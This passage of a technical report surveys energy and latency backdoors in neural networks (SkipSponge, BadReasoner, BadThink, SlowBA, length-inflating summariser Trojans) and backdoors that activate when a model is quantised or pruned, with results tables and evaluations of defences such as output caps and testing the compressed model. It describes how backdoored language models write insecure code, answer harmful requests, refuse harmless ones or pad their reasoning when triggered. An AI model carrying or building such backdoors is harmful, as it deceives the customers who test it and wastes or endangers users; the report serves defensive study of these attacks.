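For StarGAN, the researchers also asked people to judge the pictures. Each participant saw 20 sets of three pictures, one from the honest model and one from each of the two attacked models, and picked the attacked model's picture that looked more like the honest one. In the first round, 47 people took part without any background information, and 87.0% of their answers favoured SkipSponge. In the second, 16 people with a computer science background learned what to look for, and 87.2% of their answers favoured SkipSponge.

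The preference is clear, but it follows from the way the attack works. SkipSponge rejects any change that lowers the similarity to the honest pictures below the threshold, while sponge poisoning has no such rule. Te Lintelo and colleagues suggest that sponge poisoning makes StarGAN produce pictures that are realistic but look different. Customers would see only the delivered model's pictures, and the study did not test whether anyone found those suspicious without the honest ones for comparison.

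The researchers also compared the two rounds statistically and found no significant difference. This means only that they detected no effect of background knowledge on the answers, and the second group was small. They take the result as confirmation that SkipSponge is stealthier, but it does not show this.

### Noise and clipping

A customer who suspects an attack can alter the delivered parameters and hope to disrupt it. Te Lintelo and colleagues tried two simple methods in an ordinary and an adapted form:

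- Adding noise. The ordinary form adds random numbers to the weights of the convolutional layers. The adapted form adds only negative numbers, and only to the biases that SkipSponge targets.
- Clipping. The ordinary form pulls extreme weights back into a narrower range. The adapted form lowers large positive biases to a set maximum.

The table shows the extra energy use that remained, as a percentage of the honest model's energy use. Each cell lists SkipSponge first and sponge poisoning second.

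| Data and network | No defence | Noise on weights | Noise on biases | Clipped weights | Clipped biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG16 | 11.8 / 8.9 | 11.9 / 8.5 | 11.2 / 7.9 | 12.9 / 10.4 | 10.7 / 0.1 |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 6.7 / 6.4 | 6.7 / 6.0 | 4.6 / 5.7 | 6.8 / 6.5 | 6.1 / 4.1 |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | 4.0 / 32.6 | 4.1 / 32.4 | 0.4 / 32.3 | 4.2 / 32.9 | 1.5 / 32.3 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 3.0 / 22.6 | 2.9 / 22.5 | 0.8 / 22.6 | 3.1 / 22.6 | −0.1 / 22.7 |
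| GTSRB, VGG16 | 6.5 / 25.8 | 6.7 / 25.8 | 3.9 / 25.4 | 6.2 / 26.0 | 6.1 / 25.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 3.6 / 13.6 | 3.5 / 13.4 | 2.0 / 12.9 | 3.7 / 14.1 | −1.3 / 13.0 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 3.3 / 38.6 | 3.3 / 38.4 | 1.8 / 38.5 | 3.2 / 38.7 | 3.2 / 38.5 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 1.4 / 24.8 | 1.4 / 25.0 | 0.7 / 24.6 | 1.5 / 25.0 | 1.0 / 24.9 |

The ordinary forms of the defenses did almost nothing against either attack. Of the adapted forms, adding noise to the biases cut SkipSponge's average energy increase on these classifiers from 5.0% to 3.2%, and clipping the biases cut it to 3.4%. Sponge poisoning mostly withstood even the adapted forms, with one notable exception on MNIST. Te Lintelo and colleagues attribute its resistance to the fact that it changes all the parameters, so correcting the biases is not enough.

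For these repairs, the researchers increased the noise or the clipping until accuracy had fallen by 5%. SkipSponge had already lowered the accuracy of the ResNet18 for CIFAR10 from 92% to 87%, so a repair would leave it at about 82%. Adding noise to the biases cuts the model's extra energy use from 3.0% to 0.8%, but few customers would accept that loss of accuracy in return.

Clipping the biases had mixed results on the image-producing models. StarGAN ended up using about 2% less energy than the honest model, but the MNIST autoencoder still used 12.5% more, down from 13.1% before clipping. As with the pruning in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, part of the saving may not come from undoing the attack. The researchers do not report how much energy clipping would save on an honest model.

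### Retraining after the attack

Fine-pruning sets some parameters to zero and then retrains the model briefly. Te Lintelo and colleagues tested an adapted form, which removes positive biases until accuracy has fallen by 5% and then retrains for 5% of the original number of passes. They expected no benefit from the usual form, which prunes the last convolutional layer, because the extra energy use arises in earlier layers. The survey by Gu and colleagues lists fine-pruning among the defences that SkipSponge survives unless the defender adapts them, but Te Lintelo and colleagues did not test the unadapted form.

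| Data and network | SkipSponge, accuracy | SkipSponge, extra energy | Sponge poisoning, accuracy | Sponge poisoning, extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG16 | 94% → 98% | 11.8% → 11.9% | 97% → 98% | 8.9% → 7.8% |
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 94% → 98% | 6.7% → 4.5% | 98% → 99% | 6.4% → 5.7% |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | 86% → 90% | 4.0% → 1.9% | 89% → 75% | 32.6% → 31.6% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 87% → 91% | 3.0% → 0.8% | 91% → 91% | 22.6% → 22.7% |
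| GTSRB, VGG16 | 83% → 85% | 6.5% → 4.9% | 74% → 51% | 25.8% → 25.8% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 88% → 93% | 3.6% → 3.8% | 92% → 92% | 13.6% → 12.5% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 55% → 55% | 3.3% → 2.9% | 44% → 52% | 38.6% → 37.8% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 52% → 56% | 1.4% → 1.3% | 54% → 54% | 24.8% → 25.3% |

This is the most attractive defence for a classifier attacked with SkipSponge, because the short retraining usually restores most of the lost accuracy. It works best for ResNet18 on CIFAR10, which comes within a point of its honest accuracy and uses 0.8% more energy than the honest model. On GTSRB, the same network regains its honest accuracy but keeps all of the extra energy use. Sponge poisoning keeps nearly all of its effect on every classifier, and two of the VGG16 models become much less accurate.

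StarGAN fared worse under fine-pruning, which reduced SkipSponge's extra energy use from about 5% to little more than 1% but also lowered similarity to the honest pictures from 0.95 to 0.84 for age and 0.80 for hair. At 0.80, the pictures were visibly blurred and the backgrounds oversaturated.

The last method, regularised fine-tuning, retrains the model with a penalty on large parameters. The researchers again used 5% of the original passes and tried penalty strengths from 10⁻⁸ to 1. Some settings removed all the extra energy use or even brought total use below the honest level, but accuracy fell whenever the defence weakened the attack. On sponge-poisoned CIFAR10 models, the strongest penalty raised energy use further and made the models unusable. Longer retraining might restore accuracy, but it would take nearly as much computation as the reversed training Cinà and colleagues used against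 sponge poisoning. Nobody has reported trying reversed training on SkipSponge.

The adapted defences also require the customer to know that the attack works through biases. Te Lintelo and colleagues gave the defender this knowledge but did not test an attacker who expects the biases to be lowered, so their results provide little evidence of how a defence-aware version of SkipSponge would perform.

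## Extra cost only on triggered inputs

An energy cap constrains sponge poisoning and SkipSponge because both raise energy use on every input. A backdoor can avoid this constraint by making the model use extra energy only when an input contains the trigger.

Suppose a share q of the inputs contains the trigger, and the trigger multiplies the cost of an input by A. The average cost then rises by a factor of

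1 + q·(A − 1)

During the acceptance test, q is normally zero, so A does not affect the average, however large it is. After delivery, the damage also depends on q, so the attacker needs a way to get triggers into the model's inputs. An attacker could send requests to the customer's service, place content on web pages that the model reads, or choose a trigger that honest users will type.

### An energy backdoor in image classifiers

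Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, built such a backdoor for classifiers that run on zero-skipping chips. With the signs reversed so that training minimises it, their objective is

minimise over θ: λ₁·[L(ordinary) + L(triggered)] + λ₂·E(ordinary) − E(triggered)

L is the usual classification loss, and E is the smooth count of active neurons used in sponge poisoning. The λ₁ term trains the model to label both ordinary and triggered pictures correctly, the λ₂ term keeps energy use low on ordinary pictures, and the last term raises it on triggered ones. The attacker has to replace the loss function, so *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a survey by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), classes this as an attack that needs full control of the training.

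The energy terms conflict because the same neurons process pictures with and without the trigger. To help the network tell the two kinds apart, the researchers trained it in two phases. In the first, they added an extra category to the classifier's outputs and trained the network to put every triggered picture into it. In the second, they removed that category, gave the triggered pictures their true labels again and trained further, keeping the energy terms in place throughout. They decided against pushing the internal features of the two kinds of picture apart, because the features of a triggered cat might then land among those of dogs.

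The table gives accuracy followed by the energy ratio, here as a percentage.

| Data and network | Honest model | Backdoored, ordinary inputs | Backdoored, triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 94.49%, 86.59% | 94.36%, 86.29% | 92.64%, 87.30% |
| CIFAR10, MobileNetV2 | 94.35%, 81.42% | 93.15%, 81.99% | 91.97%, 83.13% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 72.90%, 86.80% | 68.02%, 87.81% | 66.14%, 89.00% |
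| TinyImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 72.66%, 80.73% | 69.39%, 82.31% | 60.66%, 83.23% |

The backdoor is best hidden in ResNet18 on CIFAR10. On ordinary pictures, the backdoored model is almost as accurate as the clean one and uses slightly less energy. But the trigger raises its energy use by only 1.2%, which gains the attacker very little. If every picture contained the trigger, a battery charge that normally lasts ten hours would run out about seven minutes early. The clean model's energy readings on ordinary pictures range from 84.96% to 88.30%, and the highest reading on a triggered picture is 88.34%.

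Some of that 1.2% may come from the trigger itself rather than the backdoor. The trigger is a gradual change in brightness laid over the picture, and Müller and Quiring found that flat, evenly coloured surfaces activate more neurons even in clean networks. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues do not report a figure for a clean model on triggered pictures, so the two effects cannot be separated. They did test nearly uniform images on clean models, and for ResNet18 these gave average ratios of 88.46% on CIFAR10 and 89.47% on TinyImageNet, both higher than the backdoor achieved. An attacker who can choose the inputs could therefore waste more energy on ResNet18 by sending such images than by backdooring it, although the images are easier to notice. On MobileNetV2, the backdoor gave higher ratios than the nearly uniform images.

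The backdoor is less well hidden on TinyImageNet. ResNet18 loses 4.9 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and MobileNetV2 loses 3.3, so a customer who requires 70% accuracy would accept both honest models and reject both backdoored ones. Energy use on ordinary pictures also rises, by 1.2% for ResNet18 and 2.0% for MobileNetV2. For MobileNetV2, this unwanted rise is larger than the 1.1% that the trigger adds. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that these fairly small networks lack the capacity to meet so many training objectives at once on a harder task.

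A customer could not safely take an energy cap from another study. Cinà and colleagues trained an honest ResNet18 on CIFAR10 that had a ratio of 0.749, while the honest model here had 0.866, so a cap based on their figure would reject it. The simulations or the versions of the network evidently differ between the two studies.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues argue in their survey that small increases in energy use can add up to a large amount over a long time. This is true of attacks that affect every input, but a backdoor's increases would add up only if triggered inputs kept arriving. If 1% of inputs contained the trigger, this backdoor would raise average energy use by about 0.01%.

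### Language models and the price of a token

An attacker can increase energy use much more in a language model than in an image classifier, whose architecture limits its energy use. A language model runs its network once for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and it keeps writing until it produces a special end marker or reaches a set limit.

*Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early backdoor attack that makes a model write endlessly. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues report that it succeeded every time with less than 1% of the training data poisoned, and that it survived later safety training. Its output is obviously abnormal, whereas later studies try to keep the answer useful and make it only several times longer.

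### Summaries that are longer than requested

In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) four models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters to summarise civil rights lawsuits or news articles. Each document came with a short and a long reference summary. In 2% of the examples that asked for a short summary, the researchers added a trigger phrase to the request and supplied the long summary as the correct answer.

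The trigger phrase made lawsuit summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times longer and news summaries 1.6 to 2.3 times longer. In honestly trained models, the same phrase changed the length by less than 7%. The difference between the two datasets roughly follows the training examples, where long summaries averaged about five times the length of short ones for lawsuits and three times for news. The attacker can therefore set the size of the effect in advance by choosing the length of the false answers.

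Another language model rated how well each summary agreed with its source, and on average the triggered summaries scored slightly higher than the short ones, so the extra length was not nonsense. A user would get about the same text as someone who had asked for a long summary. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' short summaries were between 95% and 112% as long as those of honest models, so a tight cap on average length would catch some of the poisoned models if the customer knew the average for honest ones.

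The bill grows proportionally less than the output. Li and colleagues note that output tokens typically cost five times as much as input tokens. A lawsuit in their data has about 1,108 tokens and its short summary has 30, so together they cost as much as 1,258 input tokens. If the summary becomes seven times longer, the total cost rises to that of 2,158 input tokens, an increase of about 72%.

Another version of the attack used the word "briefly" as the trigger. The training examples normally used the word "tersely" to ask for a short summary, but the poisoned ones paired "briefly" with a long summary. After training, the two Qwen3 models wrote about seven times as much when a user asked them to be brief, and the effect spread to other words with the same meaning. Honest users would set off this backdoor without help from the attacker.

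That also makes it easier to find, because a customer who words the test requests in several ways would probably run into the trigger and see the long answers. The customer would need to compare the answers carefully, since the honest models also wrote noticeably more when a synonym replaced "tersely", though the increase was smaller than in the poisoned models.

### Reasoning with adjustable length

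Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Users often pay little attention to these steps, so extra ones are less noticeable than an overlong summary. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor whose strength the attacker can adjust with each request. They trained models on examples containing a trigger word once or twice, paired with correct solutions that included one or two unnecessary rounds of checking.

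The researchers poisoned five models by training each on 200 such examples and 100 clean ones, and trained a comparison version of each on 300 clean examples. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and CoT-Flan contains a mix of logic and common-sense questions. The table shows accuracy and average output length in tokens for two of the models.

| Questions and model | Honest, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Trigger once | Trigger twice |
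|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64%, 150 | 66%, 135 | 76%, 315 | 80%, 458 |
| GSM8K, QwQ-32B | 86%, 142 | 87%, 162 | 87%, 313 | 88%, 424 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 38%, 272 | 45%, 254 | 61%, 704 | 64%, 859 |
| MATH-500, QwQ-32B | 47%, 262 | 49%, 269 | 78%, 759 | 78%, 891 |
| CoT-Flan, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 70%, 51 | 65%, 62 | 66%, 217 | 68%, 276 |
| CoT-Flan, QwQ-32B | 52%, 50 | 86%, 87 | 85%, 200 | 86%, 280 |

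Across all five models, one trigger made the output 2.2 to 4.4 times as long as the honest model's on the same prompt, and two triggers made it 2.9 to 5.8 times as long. When the researchers trained the models with up to three repetitions of the trigger, a fourth lengthened the output further. Unlike in the limit-adaptive attacks on energy use, where the trainer has to choose λ before delivery, the attacker here can start with a small increase, see what the customer tolerates and then adjust the next request.

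Yi and colleagues attribute the large accuracy gains on MATH-500, which are odd for an attack, to longer reasoning. The training solutions were mostly shorter than 500 tokens, while such models often reason for thousands, so fine-tuning had probably cut their reasoning too short and the trigger restored some of it. In those cases the customer pays more but also gets better answers. The waste is clearer for QwQ-32B on GSM8K, where two triggers raised the output from 162 to 424 tokens but accuracy by only one point, too small a gain to be meaningful on 100 test questions.

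On CoT-Flan, all five backdoored models wrote 22% to 74% more than an honest model even without the trigger. A customer who tested such questions and knew the honest model's output length could have rejected all five with a cap 20% above it. On MATH-500, the difference was at most 7% in either direction, so the same cap would have caught none of them.

In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) aimed for much longer reasoning. They used a language model to write long passages that sound like careful thought but contain no actual steps, and put them before the real solutions in the poisoned training examples. The attacker sets the length of these passages with a budget C, which the paper gives in words, characters and tokens in different places.

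| Budget C | Increase in reasoning length, GSM8K | Increase in reasoning length, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.8 times | – |
| 6,000 | 14 times | – |
| 20,000 | 30 to 40 times | 7 to 12 times |
| 40,000 | 51 to 64 times | 11 to 18 times |

The last two rows cover six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the largest model, a normal response of about 300 tokens took 5 to 10 seconds and used 0.005 kilowatt-hours on four graphics processors. A triggered response of about 10,000 tokens took 3 to 5 minutes and used 0.13 kilowatt-hours, 26 times as much energy. If 1% of requests contained the trigger, the average response would be about 32% longer.

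Liu and colleagues state that the attack preserves the final answers. Their figures support this for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, whose accuracy did not change. For two smaller models with the larger budget, the reported changes on GSM8K are −82% and −86%. Under the paper's formula, a negative number means that accuracy improved, but the honest models would then have answered fewer than a fifth of these school problems correctly. It seems more likely that accuracy fell sharply, and in either case the attack did not preserve the answers. The tests used only 15 questions per setting, and the researchers removed outliers and degenerate outputs after the runs, which could hide failures.

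They also tested whether the padding looks natural. A classifier that used features such as vocabulary and sentence length distinguished triggered from normal reasoning 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 89% on a cruder attack that repeats the solution. But its six features did not include total length. In almost every setting, all the triggered responses were more than twice as long as normal ones, so counting tokens would have separated the two far better.

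### A slower screen agent

Extra tokens also cause delays, which matter when a model has to act in time. *SlowBA* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) attacks GUI-R1, an agent that looks at screenshots and decides where to click. The trigger is an ordinary-looking pop-up notification, so a website could activate the backdoor without access to the user's instructions.

The researchers framed the attack as a constrained problem that maximises the delay on triggered screens. Accuracy and delay on ordinary screens must stay close to the honest agent's, and accuracy on triggered screens must not fall far. Because delay is hard to optimise directly, they used response length instead, which correlated strongly with delay (coefficient 0.81).

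Training again had two stages. The agent first learned to write long responses that still ended in the correct action, and then learned when to write them. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and learns to favor those that score higher. Long responses to triggered screens scored well, and responses to other screens lost points only if they exceeded 1,024 tokens. Both stages were necessary. With only the first, the agent wrote about 800 tokens whether or not the trigger was present, and with only the second, it wrote about 130.

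On web pages, the trigger increased the finished agent's output from 158 tokens to 722, but increased delay by only 67% and energy use by 65%. In a trial on a railway booking site, buying a ticket took 15.5 seconds with the pop-up and 9.0 seconds without it.

This attack also failed to satisfy all its constraints. Accuracy fell from 67.5% to 63.1% on ordinary web pages and to 49.3% on triggered pages. The pop-up itself explains part of the second drop, since it lowered the honest agent's accuracy to 60.5%. The backdoor reduced accuracy only slightly on desktop screens, but on Android it lowered accuracy on ordinary screens from 43.6% to 38.4%. A customer with a strict accuracy requirement could reject the web and Android versions without seeing the trigger.

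### Prompts, filters and retraining

Asking the model to be concise, the easiest defence, hardly helped when Yi and colleagues tried it. QwQ-32B still wrote 303 tokens on GSM8K with one trigger and 396 with two, compared with 313 and 424 without the instruction. Fine-tuning the models again on 100 clean examples did not remove the backdoor either.

Li and colleagues tested seven defences on the screen agent. They blurred the screenshots in two ways, compressed them, stored the model's weights at lower precision, retrained the agent on clean data and applied two published backdoor detectors. Retraining reduced the extra length most, but triggered responses were still 275% longer than ordinary ones, compared with 359% without a defence. The increase was 326% with image compression and at least 350% with each of the other five defences.

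Retraining works better if the customer knows what to remove. In the summarisation study, Li and colleagues used a scanner to search for likely triggers, then trained each poisoned model to give normal answers when the recovered phrase was present. This took 300 clean examples and brought output length back to 100–114% of normal. They did not measure the quality of the summaries afterwards or test an attacker who expected this defence.

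Customers can also watch for unusually long responses once the model is in use. A backdoor that causes wrong labels may go unnoticed because nobody knows the correct ones, but a service that charges by the token already counts tokens. Customers can use the count to find expensive requests, but not to tell whether a trigger or the difficulty of the request made them expensive, and by then they have already paid.

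### Caps on output length

A token cap stops the model after a fixed number of tokens. Gu and colleagues distinguish it from softer controls, such as asking for short answers or training a model to reason briefly. These can work well in ordinary use, and one shortened solutions to GSM8K problems from 741 to 225 tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. But only a cap enforced by the software that runs the model guarantees a maximum length, and it doesn't need to recognise an attack to do so. Each output token requires another run of the network, so the cap also limits computation.

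The customer can cap response length without the trainer's cooperation, and hidden behaviour in the weights cannot raise the cap. In the *BadThink* example, a cap of 2,000 tokens would limit the 10,000-token response to 6.7 times the normal length of 300 tokens, instead of 33 times.

However, the user may pay for those 2,000 tokens and get no answer, because the padding comes before the real solution and the model would probably reach the cap first. Without the cap, the user would pay more but get a correct answer. Anyone who repeats the request with the trigger still in it pays again. A summary that stops early is less of a problem, because the part already written is still useful.

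A generous cap on response length may do little to reduce the delay. When Li and colleagues lowered the screen agent's cap from 8,192 to 2,048 tokens, the trigger still increased the delay by 49%, down from 67%. Triggered responses averaged only 722 tokens, so the lower cap affected only the longest ones. They did not test a cap of 500, which would have cut off many more.

Adjustable attacks are harder to stop with a cap on response length. The backdoored DeepSeek-R1-7B writes an average of 254 tokens on an ordinary MATH-500 problem and 315 on a GSM8K problem with one trigger. A single cap for both datasets has to leave room for the harder MATH-500 problems, so a moderate attack on GSM8K problems can stay under it. A cap of 300 tokens would stop many of the triggered responses but would also cut off untriggered responses to harder problems.

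Gu and colleagues warn in their survey that caps most hurt legitimate users with long or difficult requests. They prefer limits that adapt to the difficulty of the question, but these require estimating that difficulty before the model answers. In the summarisation models, a triggered summary is about as long as one that a user has asked to be long, so no single cap can block one and allow the other. An application that knows which kind of summary the user wants could set separate limits, for instance 60 tokens for a short lawsuit summary and 300 for a long one. The trigger could then at most double the length of a typical short summary of 30 tokens.

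Agents also need a limit on the whole task, because a cap on each response does not stop an agent from taking more steps. Gu and colleagues point out that a system can stay within every local limit and still exceed its total budget.

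## Backdoors that appear after the model is compressed

Many customers compress a model before using it because the delivered version is too large for their phones, sensors or graphics cards. Compression changes the parameters slightly, and a dishonest trainer can exploit this by delivering a model that behaves normally until the customer compresses it. If the customer runs the acceptance test on the delivered version, the test won't reveal the backdoor.

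### Rounding and removing parameters

Trainers usually deliver each parameter as a 32-bit or 16-bit number. Quantisation stores it with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 GB at 32 bits, 7 GB at 8 bits and about 3.5 GB at 4 bits.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so quantisation has to round the parameters. Common methods divide the parameters into blocks and scale a grid of permitted values to match the largest parameter in each block. For example, if the largest parameter in a block is 0.7, the grid might consist of the multiples of 0.1 from −0.7 to 0.7.

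| Parameter | Stored as | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.249 | 0.2 | −0.049 |
| 0.251 | 0.3 | +0.049 |
| 0.349 | 0.3 | −0.049 |

If compression rounds each parameter to the nearest 0.1, for example, 0.249 becomes 0.2, while 0.251 and 0.349 both become 0.3. In an honest model, these rounding errors mostly behave like random noise and hardly change the answers. But a trainer who can predict the rounding can choose parameters whose rounding errors combine to create a backdoor. Many full-precision models also round to the same compressed model, which gives the trainer some freedom to make the two versions behave differently.

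Pruning can lower the energy use of a sponge-poisoned model, but it can also activate a backdoor. Pruning software often sets half of the parameters to zero, choosing them by their size and sometimes also by how active their inputs are.

### The attacker's objective

In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) name outsourced training as one way a customer could get a model whose backdoor appears after compression. They define the attack on a classifier by four conditions.

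| Version of the model | Ordinary input | Input with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Correct label | Correct label |
| Compressed | Correct label | Attacker's label |

If Q(θ) stands for the compressed parameters, the attacker wants to

maximise over θ: H(Q(θ)), subject to accuracy(θ) ≥ a*, accuracy(Q(θ)) ≥ a* and H(θ) ≈ 0

This kind of backdoor stays inactive until the model is compressed, whereas an ordinary backdoor is already active in the delivered model. Attacks of this kind on language models often need no trigger in the input, because compression itself makes the model misbehave on everyday requests.

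The trainer doesn't control how the customer compresses the model, but most customers use one of a few standard tools, often with default settings. A trainer can design a single model so that the backdoor appears after compression with any of several of these tools.

### The first demonstrations

In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (April 2021), Tian, Suya and colleagues hid backdoors that either 8-bit quantisation or pruning would activate. They used three image classifiers and pictures from CIFAR10 and GTSRB, with a white square as the trigger. Before compression, the models labelled 91% to 99% of triggered pictures correctly, so even someone who knew the trigger would have found nothing wrong. After quantisation, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered pictures, depending on the network and dataset, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 0.5 percentage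 points.

The attack was less reliable than these averages suggest. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, the mean success rate over five models was 80% with a standard deviation of 37 points, which is consistent with four successes and one near-total failure.

The attack's success also depended on which sample pictures the customer used to set the quantisation grid. When the customer used photographs of house numbers instead of training pictures, the attack's success rate on the same ResNet-18 models averaged 69%. Pruning activated the backdoor more consistently, with success rates of 89% to 99% when the customer removed the share of parameters that the attacker expected.

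*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) tested several levels of quantisation. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 pictures, followed by the share of triggered pictures that received the attacker's label.

| Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 85.7%, 29.3% | 85.7%, 30.8% | 81.6%, 96.2% |
| ResNet18 | 93.3%, 11.3% | 91.4%, 99.2% | 88.6%, 100% |
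| MobileNetV2 | 92.3%, 9.2% | 91.2%, 96.6% | 79.8%, 99.9% |

Assigning about 10% of pictures to the attacker's category at 32 bits is not a sign of a backdoor, since one CIFAR10 picture in ten belongs to that category anyway. The backdoor in VGG16 was less well hidden at 32 bits and did not activate at 8 bits. A customer who tested the 8-bit version and later switched to 4 bits to save memory would have activated the backdoor after the test.

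An accuracy requirement on the compressed model would not have caught the backdoored networks. At 4 bits, the honestly trained networks scored 71.0%, 84.7% and 66.8%. All three backdoored networks scored higher, presumably because their training accounted for the rounding.

Hong and colleagues also built models that stop working when compressed. A ResNet18's accuracy fell from 93.2% at full precision to 10.0% at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing. A customer who measured accuracy again after compression would notice the drop.

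### Language models

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. They gave each model one of three faults: writing insecure code, refusing harmless requests, or mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers. They prepared each model so that the fault would appear under any of three simple quantisation methods that users can apply on their own computers.

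*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a popular file format for running language models on personal computers. GGUF's quantisation methods adjust the grid of allowed values to each model, which makes the rounding harder to predict. Volunteers often compress models and share the results, so an honest volunteer can unknowingly activate and spread the backdoor.

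The table shows how often each fault occurred. "GGUF" means nine variants of that format, all targeted by the same model.

| Model and fault | Compression | Honest, full precision | Tampered, full precision | Tampered, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3B, insecure code | Three simple methods | 29.5% | 17.4% | 93–97% |
| Phi-2, insecure code | Three simple methods | 21.8% | 2.0% | 78–82% |
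| Gemma-2B, refusals | Three simple methods | 0.2% | 0.7% | 26–39% |
| Gemma-2B, brand mentions | Three simple methods | 0% | 0.1% | 66–75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, insecure code | GGUF | 28.5% | 0% | 56–89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals | GGUF | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21–32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, brand mentions | GGUF | 0.1% | 0.9% | 24–86% |

At full precision, the tampered models wrote safer code than the untampered ones, so a customer comparing suppliers on security might have preferred them. General ability tests did not reveal the tampering after compression either. In the GGUF variant where Llama mentioned McDonald's in 86% of its answers, it scored 65.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.5% at full precision.

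Safety training did not prevent the attack. In *Mind the Gap*, four tampered models that had been safety-trained complied with at most 15% of harmful requests at full precision, but with 75% to 94% in a 4-bit GGUF format. The method worked only partly in other formats. With GPTQ, which uses sample text to reduce rounding errors, insecure code rose from 4% to 57%, but brand mentions rose only from 0.5% to 1.1%.

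### Pruned language models

In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) used pruning as the trigger. They also pruned the honest models in the same ways, to separate the attack's effect from the damage pruning does by itself. The table below gives the share of harmful requests each model answered, with the honest model's figure in brackets. Wanda and SparseGPT are two standard pruning methods, and "2 in 4" means the software removes two of every four neighbouring parameters.

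| Model | Unpruned | Wanda, half removed | SparseGPT, half removed | SparseGPT, 2 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% (7.7%) | 93.0% (22.0%) | 86.7% (17.3%) | 50.7% (25.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% (7.3%) | 92.3% (16.3%) | 36.0% (14.3%) | 19.3% (18.7%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0% (3.0%) | 80.7% (3.7%) | 89.3% (5.0%) | 70.7% (17.0%) |

The attack worked very well with Wanda but unevenly with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining parameters to compensate for the ones it removes. For Llama with 2-in-4 pruning, the tampered model's 19.3% was hardly worse than the untampered model's figure, so nearly all of the increase came from ordinary pruning damage. Without that comparison, the attack would have looked modestly successful.

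In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), translation models that never confused friend and foe in full-precision tests swapped them in up to 85% of cases after quantisation. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attacker who supplies only an adapter (a small set of extra weights that customises an existing model) and does not know how the customer will quantise the model. A customer who outsources only the fine-tuning of a trusted model could therefore be exposed too.

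### Testing the version that will run

Testing the full-precision model more thoroughly does not solve the problem, because that model behaves well. Tian and colleagues compare the attack to a familiar security flaw in which a program checks a file and an attacker replaces it before the program uses it. They recommend testing the model in the exact form in which it will run.

They tried this with MNTD, a scanner that learns from thousands of example models to tell clean ones from backdoored ones. The CIFAR10 scores below give the probability that MNTD rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect scanner would score 1.

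| Network | Quantisation backdoor, before → after | Pruning backdoor, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.49 → 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.89 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 → 0.99 | 0.52 → 1.00 |
| MobileNet | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 1.00 |

The scores rest on small numbers of models, but the improvement is large and appears in every row.

How much the customer gains from testing the compressed model depends on the kind of fault. If the model is a language model that refuses a quarter of harmless requests, ten ordinary requests have a 94% chance of exposing the fault. Insecure code takes more effort to detect, since the customer has to check the code for vulnerabilities as well as run it. If the backdoor also needs a trigger, a customer testing the compressed model faces the same problem as someone looking for an ordinary backdoor.

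A backdoor may be even harder to find in a quantised model than in a full-precision one. Some scanners search for triggers by following gradients, but rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Tian and colleagues therefore did not run one of their two scanners on quantised models. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) examines how detection rates fall when defenders scan quantised models. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) notes that scanners can miss less common backdoors, such as those that respond to a trigger only in certain categories of image.

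*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* found that the backdoor's effect varied between quantisation methods and could not be predicted from bit-width alone. An audit therefore has to use the customer's own compression tool, settings and sample data, and the customer has to repeat it after changing any of them. This also limits what a model-sharing site can certify, because it does not know how each user will compress the model.

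In most poisoning attacks, the customer has no clean reference model, but here the full-precision version can partly serve as one. If the full-precision and compressed versions give very different outputs for the same inputs, something is wrong. This comparison misses faults present in both versions, and it misses a triggered backdoor unless the test inputs contain the trigger.

### Noise and retraining

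Adding small random numbers to the parameters before quantisation pushes some of them across a rounding boundary and can break the pattern the attacker relied on. Egashira and colleagues tried this in 2024 on a Phi-2 model that wrote insecure code.

| Noise level | Secure code after 8-bit quantisation | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|
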